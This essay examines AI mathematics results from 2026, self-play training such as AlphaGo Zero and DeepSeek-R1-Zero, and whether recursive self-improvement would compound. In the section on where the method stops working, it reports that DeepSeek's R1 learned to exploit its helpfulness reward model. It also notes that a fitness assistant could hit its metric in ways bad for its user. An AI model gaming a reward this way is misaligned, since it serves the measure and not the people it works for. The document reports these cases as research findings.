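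A more striking result came in May, when OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof has already led to further work, and presents ten more results, produced by an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Willison's (2026) blog post of the same name notes that each of these ten results reportedly cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Some mathematicians were unhappy with how OpenAI had presented the work, and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports their criticism of its academic rigour. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according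 to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this, but if the accusation is true, some of the most important steps may have come from people.

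On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI considered the model's work worth publishing for about 9% of the problems. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science.

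The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from a fixed procedure and each used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That suggests a person had little opportunity to steer the model through each proof. But OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't check how much help they contained.

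Checking of these results has only begun. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which relays reporting by Retraction Watch, says that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These 17 are a small share of the 722 papers, but OpenAI found the problems in its own audit, and outside mathematicians will probably find more. An independent advisory group of mathematicians discussed the release with OpenAI but has not endorsed the results.

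For many of the proofs, OpenAI also supplied versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A proof that passes is very likely valid for the statement written in Lean, but a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem and adds no convenient assumptions. Some of the ordinary manuscripts are also very hard to read. The Information Age article, written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who found one so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor.

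It would be surprising if all these results turned out to be wrong or already known. If even a few of the major ones are correct and new, the simple version of the ceiling is false for today's AI systems. That wouldn't show that human data alone was enough, because reinforcement learning probably contributed a great deal. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's team credited its success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reinforcement learning and extra computing power for each answer. Google also used reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data for its Olympiad model, according to a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

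The results are weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, because people had posed the problems in human terms and a model could perhaps solve them by combining known techniques in new ways. The Greek writer Giorgos Evangelopoulos, quoted by NewsNowGR, compares this to finding a needle after someone else has built the barn and shown you where to look. But mathematicians often have to invent new concepts to prove old conjectures, and some of the manuscripts may contain such concepts. A Lean check can't show whether they do, so experts will have to understand the proofs to find out.

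Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof without observing the world. A new concept in physics or biology has to improve predictions about real things. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system might propose such concepts very quickly, but testing them would still require waiting for chemicals to react or organisms to grow.

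## Can a system improve from its own experience without human data?

In board games, systems can improve from their own experience without human data. In 2017, DeepMind built programs that started with only the rules of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), learned by playing against themselves, and beat the strongest programs of the time. Developers have since applied part of the method to language models, which can get much better at mathematics and programming by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. But these models learn from trillions of tokens of text before the practice begins, so "no human data" describes only one stage of their training.

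### Learning Go from the rules

The first AlphaGo learned from human experts' moves and then from games against itself. DeepMind trained the successor, AlphaGo Zero, without the human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in the company's announcement that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which combines a neural network with a search so that each improves the other. For any position $s$, the network outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of who will win, $v$. Both outputs are useless at the start because the network's parameters are random.

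Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet, and the network evaluates that position. Along the way, it chooses the move with the highest value of

$$Q + U, \qquad U \propto \frac{P}{1+N}.$$

$Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, $P$ is the probability the network gave the move, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with the moves the network gave the highest probabilities, and turns to others if those lead to bad positions.

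The program then counts how often the search tried each move. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but 960 of the 1,600 simulations chose it, the search raises its probability to 60%. The program picks its moves using these improved probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner, $z$.

Training then adjusts the network to reduce

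$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second falls as the network's move probabilities approach the search's, so minimizing it pushes the 10% in the example towards 60%. The third discourages large parameters $\theta$, to prevent overfitting. In the next round, the search starts from the improved network and finds even better moves.

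AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from its own output. Training a language model this way is likely to cause model collapse, but each round of AlphaGo Zero's training added information. The search looked further ahead than the network could alone, and the rules of Go determined the true result of each game. The games also got harder as the program improved, because its opponent was always exactly as strong as it was.

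AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. It trained for about three days in all, on 4.9 million games. DeepMind then trained a larger version for about 40 days on 29 million games and played it against AlphaGo Master, which used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Later in 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The researchers applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go, training a separate network for each game. The chess and shogi networks played champion programs, and the Go network played a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

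| Program | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100 wins |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. These times are less remarkable than they sound because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. Four hours on that many chips equals more than two years on one.

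### What human games would have added

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves, then let it play with the same kind of search. This player was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Training on human games helped it early on but apparently limited how strong it could become.

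AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. Unlike human beginners, who learn about ladders (long capturing sequences) almost immediately, it learned them much later in its training. This is fairly strong evidence that a system can form strategies that aren't copies of human ones, at least when the rules fully define its environment.

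Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search rather than from what its network had learned. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the full program scored 5,185. The network alone, playing the move it ranked highest without any search, scored 3,055, slightly below the early AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. A system can therefore perform far beyond human level even if the part that learned does not, provided it has the computing power to search every time it acts.

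People still supplied the rules, the scoring and the learning method, which for Go amount to very little. In medicine or politics, nobody can write down the rules that determine what happens next, so a system has no perfect simulator in which to play 29 million rounds.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The nearest equivalent for a language model came from DeepSeek in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples. They suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would find. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, practised on questions with known answers, and its reward was simply

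$$\text{reward} = \text{accuracy} + \text{format}.$$

The accuracy part depended on whether the final answer matched the answer key or the program passed its tests. The format part required the model to put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the others:

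$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ became more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four of the 16 were right, each right answer would get an $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, ignoring the format reward. If all 16 were right or all were wrong, there would be no difference to learn from. As with filtering by a verifier, the useful questions are the ones the model sometimes gets right, but here the set of useful questions changes as the model improves during training.

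After 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million answers, the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the earlier reported figure of 71.0%.) Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model also began to write much longer answers, check its work and try alternatives, although nobody had given it examples of this. Performance jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, so part of the gain came from using more computation on each problem.

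Human data went into almost every part of the training except the worked solutions. DeepSeek had pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of their reasoning indirectly. Reinforcement learning then used about 80,000 questions, many from exams, competitions and programming sites, which came with answers or tests. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules, whereas this training was more like giving a well-read student a huge book of exercises with the answers in the back.

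R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at general tasks such as writing. For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the company had people rewrite examples in a natural style and check them, and it added rewards for helpful and harmless answers. At least in this case, human judgement helped most on tasks without an answer key. The score on Arena-Hard, the test of instruction-following that Jin and colleagues also used, rose from 53.6 to 92.3. The AIME score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%, and the score on a Chinese mathematics olympiad fell from 88.1% to 78.8%.

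### A model that sets its own exercises

A fixed set of human-written problems runs out, and people may eventually be unable to write new ones hard enough for the model. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had one model both invent problems and solve them, and used Python to check its work.

Suppose a program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. The system can make three kinds of task from this program. The model may have to work out the output from the program and the input. It may have to find any input that gives 12, such as [1, 2, 3] or [6]. Or it may see several inputs and outputs with a short description and have to write the program. Python then tests that program on examples the model hasn't seen.

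Python also checks the problems. It runs each proposed program to see that it works, rejects those that use certain risky packages, and runs the rest twice to confirm that the results match. The process began with a single trivial program that returns whatever it is given, and Zhao and colleagues say that it could have begun without one.

To stop the model from inventing pointless problems, they reward a problem according to the share of attempts at it that succeed, $\bar r$:

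$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward formula is described as favouring moderate difficulty, but it gives the highest reward to problems that the model can barely solve. With eight attempts, a problem solved once earns 0.875 and one solved four times earns 0.5. This keeps the model working on problems near the limit of its ability, though it may also reward problems that the model solves only by luck.

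They tried this on versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and compared them with models that other researchers had trained on human-selected problems.

| Model | Selected problems used | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Qwen, before | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Standard Qwen, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen Coder, before | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
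| Qwen Coder, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Standard Qwen, after Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 (maths) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | – | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |

The gain in mathematics is the most interesting result, because the model had practised only on programs. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat the previous best by 1.8 points without any human-selected problems. But their model started from Qwen Coder, while the previous best started from standard Qwen. When both methods started from the same model, training on human problems gave the better average, 48.6 against 46.8. Alibaba's ordinary instruction-tuned version also did about as well as standard Qwen trained with Absolute Zero, which suggests that much of the improvement came from using what the model had already learned.

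The starting model also affected the results. The gain rose from 5.7 points for a Coder model with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, which was much weaker to begin with, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-selected mathematics. It also occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found alarming enough to call for work on safety. The name "zero data" is misleading if readers take it to mean that the system could have started from nothing, because a random network would never have written a valid Python program.

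### New ability, or ability the model already had?

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek think their model succeeded because pretraining gave it plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then find and strengthen the good ones. If reinforcement learning does nothing more, a model's own experience may be unable to take it beyond what it learned in pretraining.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. (Andrew Zhao, who led the work on Absolute Zero, was also involved.) Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, then

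$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k.$$

In a hypothetical example, a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

By the usual measure, the trained model is 15 times as good. Given enough attempts, the base model solves more.

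Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Further training often raised the score on one attempt but lowered the share of problems the models could solve in 256 attempts.

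Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base models' rarest successes, because a model with hundreds of attempts can hit a numerical answer by accident. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school problems in one set and for five of six AIME problems. Guessing is even less likely to explain the correct programs, which had to pass every test. The researchers also found that the base models could already have produced the trained models' solutions with reasonable probability. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

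This is good evidence about the models they tested, but there are three reasons not to treat it as a general limit.

Making a rare success reliable can amount to a new ability on longer problems. Suppose a problem has five steps, and the base model gets each right 1% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts. If practice raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem 59% of the time. The base model could sometimes do each step, but in practice no user would have got the full solution from it. Yue and colleagues recognise the difficulty with counting any eventual success as an ability, since random typing would also produce a correct proof eventually. They answer that the base models needed only a realistic number of attempts, which is true of their test problems but may not be true of harder ones.

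The training runs were also fairly small. The longest-trained programming model for which Yue and colleagues give details practised on 12,000 problems for 832 steps, and they name longer training and interaction with an environment as possible ways past the limit. Later in 2025, researchers at Nvidia tried longer training with a method called ProRL. They reported that a small model learned to solve some tasks that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains depended on the task, so this doesn't overturn the earlier finding, but it suggests that the limit is specific to particular training runs.

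AlphaGo Zero started from random play and reached professional level at Go through reinforcement learning, even though no feasible number of random games would include one at that level. However, it used search to improve every move, and the game was small enough to explore. Today's language models usually get a single score at the end of a long answer, which gives very little information about which steps were good.

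Mathematical results from 2026 strengthen the case that reinforcement learning can give models new abilities, but don't prove it. If a model proves a conjecture that experts couldn't, it seems a weak objection that its base model might have done so in a million attempts. But the laboratories combine reinforcement learning with larger base models and far more computation per answer, and the gain could come from any of these. To separate them, someone would have to run the base model on the same conjectures many times and check the results, which outsiders can't do with an unreleased model. Based on the evidence, I think practice first sharpens abilities acquired in pretraining and can go further when it is long and varied enough, but how much further is unknown.

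### Experience outside the classroom

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue more broadly in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data is reaching its limits. They predict that agents will come to learn mostly from long streams of their own actions and the results. They want rewards to come from effects in the world rather than a person's opinion of an answer. A fitness assistant, for instance, could learn from whether its user's resting heart rate fell, rather than whether the user liked the advice.

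That would avoid the main weakness of thumbs-up ratings, but people would still be needed, because somebody has to decide to measure heart rate, and an assistant could lower it in ways that are bad for the user. The measurements also record a person's behaviour, so by a broad definition they are human data. The essay is best read as a research programme. Learning from consequences has worked very well in Go, but that success doesn't establish that the consequences of ordinary life are clear enough to learn from.

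*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues that progress will depend on whether systems can learn from their own experience. It considers the shortage of independent evidence that text is true a bigger problem than any shortage of text, and one that more computing power can't solve. It says agents need environments that give consistent answers within a known time, rank results by relevance alone, and allow outcomes to be checked independently, such as whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived.

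They illustrate the problem with an agent that buys supplies in six steps, from finding a supplier to confirming delivery. Failures compound across the steps, as errors do in a chain of facts. If the environment responds correctly 90% of the time at each step, and failures are independent, the purchase succeeds 53% of the time. At 80% a step, it succeeds 26% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the agent never gets a second try. If it can notice a failure and repeat the step once, and the tries are independent, each step's success rate rises from 90% to 99% and the whole purchase succeeds 94% of the time. Ding and Wang correctly reply that retries use up time and queries, but the simple calculation still makes unreliable environments look worse than they need to be.

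When a system learns from its environment, the kind of unreliability in that environment matters more than the amount. If a good plan succeeds 53% of the time because websites fail at random, and a bad plan succeeds 10% of the time, reinforcement learning will still favour the good plan over enough attempts, though the failures slow learning down. But if the environment rewards the agent whenever it fills in a form a certain wrong way, more attempts will only teach the agent to do that.

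Ding and Wang, who work for Alibaba, conclude that commercial supply platforms are an especially good training ground. Their argument for checkable outcomes doesn't depend on that conclusion. They propose experiments that could prove them wrong, but the case so far is mostly theoretical. A delivery record can also show that the right goods arrived on time, but not whether buying them was sensible.

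### Where the method stops working

The successes are in games, formal proofs and programming, where a verifier can check whether the result is right. Genewein and colleagues mention several recent achievements by AI systems that fit this pattern, including faster methods of multiplying matrices, the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand weaknesses in the core of the Linux operating system. A person can confirm that such a weakness is real without understanding how the system found it.

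Guo and colleagues conclude that machines trained this way are poised to surpass people at any task that a verifier can effectively evaluate. That goes further than their results, since a verifier can reject every attempt a model makes without helping it find a correct answer. The claim also covers fewer tasks than it seems to, because even much of mathematics couldn't be checked until someone had put it into a formal language. The researchers left mathematical proofs out of their training questions because correctness was too hard to determine.

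When no rule can judge an answer, as in writing, developers usually fall back on a reward model, which is trained to score answers. DeepSeek used one for helpfulness and found that with too much training, R1 learned to exploit it. The company therefore used those rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. AlphaZero could play as many games as DeepMind would pay for without this problem, because the rules of chess determine who wins. With a reward model, developers have to stop training before the system gets too good at exploiting it, which is a serious handicap for a method that is supposed to lead to superintelligence.

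Some results can be checked, but only slowly. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on large software projects because the tests took too long, and R1 was not much better at this work than the company's earlier model. Experiments on living things take far longer. A laboratory that could complete 1,000 of them a day would need more than 14 years to make as many attempts as R1-Zero did.

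## Would repeated rounds of improvement compound or level off?

Rounds of improvement compound if each better system speeds up research by more than the next improvement has become harder to find. Otherwise, each round takes longer than the last, although progress may still go a long way before it becomes slow. On current estimates, AI progress probably would not accelerate by itself. But the estimates are rough, and some plausible changes to them would reverse that conclusion.

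### Better designs, better data and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues compare the ways AI systems could improve their successors with the ways people became more capable. For an AI system, genetic improvement means changing its design, including its code, training method and chips. Human genes change over many generations, but an AI system or its developer can edit code at any time, so Genewein and colleagues think genetic improvement could matter more for AI than it has for people since our species appeared.

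Memetic improvement, like human culture, works through data that saves someone effort later. Examples include loops that train a model on users' conversations or on its own checked answers.

Cooperative improvement comes from division of labour. Einstein couldn't have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every physics book of his time. If specialisation saves resources, a group can use the savings to add members, who can specialise further. Today's groups of AI agents mostly gain from working in parallel, because the "specialists" are usually one general model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether cooperative improvement will matter much for AI.

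A system's design limits how capable it can become with ideal data, and the data it learns from determines how close it gets to that limit. A loop that improves only the data should therefore level off. Suppose each round of training teaches a model to solve 30% of the problems it still gets wrong on a fixed test. If it starts at 50%, it reaches 65% after one round and almost 99% after ten. The first round adds 15 percentage points and the tenth adds 0.6.

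Harder problems would keep such a loop going longer, and the limit may be far above human ability. AlphaZero had a fixed design and learned only from better and better games, yet it beat the champion programs. Outside games, somebody or something has to keep supplying good judgements. Meta's social chatbot kept improving over many rounds, but paid annotators had to compare new replies, and mainly engagement improved.

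To raise the limit itself, someone has to find a better design or training method. The debate about compounding is mostly about what happens when AI systems do that research.

### How fast would each doubling follow the last?

Economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI, let $A$ be software efficiency, which doubles when developers can get the same result with half the computing power. If $R$ is the amount of research going on, then

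$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much it helps to have more researchers at once. The difficulty exponent, $\beta$, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Their ratio,

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta},$$

is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input, as long as both grow steadily.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency lets the developer run twice as many artificial researchers, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\beta(r-1)}$. With $\beta = 1$, each doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

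| $r$ | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 87% of the last | 6 months |
| 1.0 | Same as the last | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 23% longer than the last | 30 months |

When $r$ is 1.2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in less than eight months. That can't happen, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth. An $r$ below 1 rules out a runaway, but progress could still be very fast for a while. At 0.7, ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient in two and a half years.

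This is the same kind of test as the one for the user-data loop, with artificial researchers in place of users. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a similar "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. A developer could pass the threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold, for example because companies are buying many more chips, so speed alone doesn't show whether a developer has passed it.

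### Published estimates of r

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) makes the best-known argument that $r$ exceeds 1. It compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of researchers has to grow to sustain that improvement. Studies of language models found that efficiency doubled about every eight months for training and about every four for running a model, and Eth and Davidson settled on six months for both. Research effort has probably doubled more slowly than that, so in the model, automated research would accelerate.

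Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI were less sure. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they estimated $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as the measure of research. The central estimates were all above 1, but with very wide margins. They also tried a second method based on OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022:

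$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67\times 1.3 + 0.33\times 0.85} \approx 0.96.$$

The top of the fraction is the yearly growth of software efficiency. The bottom is the growth of computing power and staff, weighted by their estimated shares of the research budget. (All the growth rates are in natural logarithms, so 1.1 means roughly a tripling.)

None of these numbers is very reliable. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, modern language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out academic research that the company uses. Academic resources have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them might raise $r$. For output, the researchers had only an average rate of progress and had to assume it was constant.

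The model may be wrong for this purpose. Jones wrote it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Taken literally, it implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, although some discoveries have to come before others. It also treats a smarter researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, but Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world.

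The most serious problem is that researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. If AI systems multiply while the computing power for experiments stays fixed, each new researcher adds less. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under one common assumption, this limit cuts the effective $r$ to a third, which puts all their estimates below 1. The second estimate falls to about 0.32. At that value, each doubling would take 60% longer than the last, and ten doublings would take about 15 years if the first took a month.

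Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. They argue that better algorithms would also shorten training runs, which would otherwise hold up each new generation for months. However, a developer could use a doubling in training efficiency either to halve the length of a run or to train a stronger model, but not to do both in full.

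The reply works only if small experiments are a good guide to large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better pretraining methods multiplied efficiency by 1.5 a year at small scale but by 2.5 a year at the scale of leading models. If the best ideas help only large models, automated researchers will need large experiments to find them. But developers may have found such ideas because they were building increasingly large models and had little reason to look for other kinds.

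### How much research AI does now

AI systems have become much better at parts of research. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

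AI companies also use these systems far more. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the sharpest rise, in late July, came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful, but it measures spending, not discoveries.

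One attempt to measure discoveries uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Over 82 improvements, mostly by people, training became 33 times as fast, or about 4.4% faster per improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed.

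METR then gave six AI models the March 2026 record and up to $10,000 each to improve on it. It estimated that spending the same amount on human work would have produced a gain of about 4%. The models made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already refined the program many times, but an AI system building its own successor will face the same difficulty.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent in research to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it clears them quickly, and after that only a taller robot would help. An agent's early results can therefore look like the start of an acceleration even if it has already found nearly everything it can.

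### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer the most explicit test so far. They ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power, and multiply three quantities:

$$\begin{aligned}&\text{return to research}\\ &\times\ \text{effect of capability on research effort}\\ &\times\ \text{effect of efficiency on capability} > 1.\end{aligned}$$

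The return to research is the same quantity as $r$. They estimate it at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15% for that effort to double in response.

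To estimate how much each point adds to productivity, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies found no clear gain from using AI for programming, and one well-known trial found that it slowed experienced developers down. More recently, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

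Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but seem to be getting stronger. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, since people are poor judges of their own productivity. It also covers only people's work, which is one part of research. If pay is a third of the cost of research and computing power is the rest, fourfold productivity raises total research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

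The loop may also be stronger than this. An average over 16 points can't show a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, the gain there would be well over 15% a point. The return to research is also uncertain because estimates of software progress vary. Genewein and colleagues cite about six times a year, while a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho, which covers every stage of training, is ten times. The table shows how the threshold changes if research effort still triples each year.

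| Yearly growth of software efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

A gain of 9% a point would be roughly at the threshold at six times a year and above it at ten. The higher figures may partly reflect a faster recent increase in research effort, which would lower the return again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The negative conclusion is still more likely, mainly because the productivity figure is so generous, but it depends on numbers that only the companies could measure properly.

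METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes its calibration as a very loose first draft. It lists several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them, so it doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Spurts and narrow gains

Even if progress starts to accelerate, it may soon stop. Suppose training has two parts that each take half the computing power, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises that figure only to 1.98, and no improvement to that part can raise it past 2. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of progress a growth spurt.

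The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The company could have AI systems review the code too, but it would then need another way to check how well they review.

An acceleration could also be limited to tasks that are easy to check. AI systems might keep improving at optimising code, and so at making AI more efficient, without getting much better at medicine or management. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes what he considers almost the default view, that general superintelligence will arrive soon after AI research is automated. He argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of problems, and that the only source is slow, expensive work in the real world.

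This seems right about much of business and politics, where what counts as a good solution depends on what people want and how they react. It is less convincing for mathematics or programming, where a system can invent and check many of its own problems. Cunningham and colleagues also allow that narrow progress might spread. For example, an AI system good only at optimisation might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field.

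Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered web pages and better material for the later stages of training. If people produced most of that material, past progress would be a poor guide to what automated researchers could do alone. Ho and Whitfill say such a finding could make them less confident in a software intelligence explosion. They propose experiments to separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

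Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering probably gives a one-time boost, but that developers could keep producing data for the later stages, increasingly with AI's help. Revenue may also help, because developers can earn more from a more capable model and spend the income on data and chips. That loop is slower than a software-only loop because people have to sell the model, hire experts and build data centres.

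### The evaluation problem

All these loops need a way to tell whether a new system is better than the old one. Genewein and colleagues think tests for this would have to give frequent feedback, measure general ability rather than skill at particular tasks, and still work when no person can do what the system does. No one knows how to build such tests.

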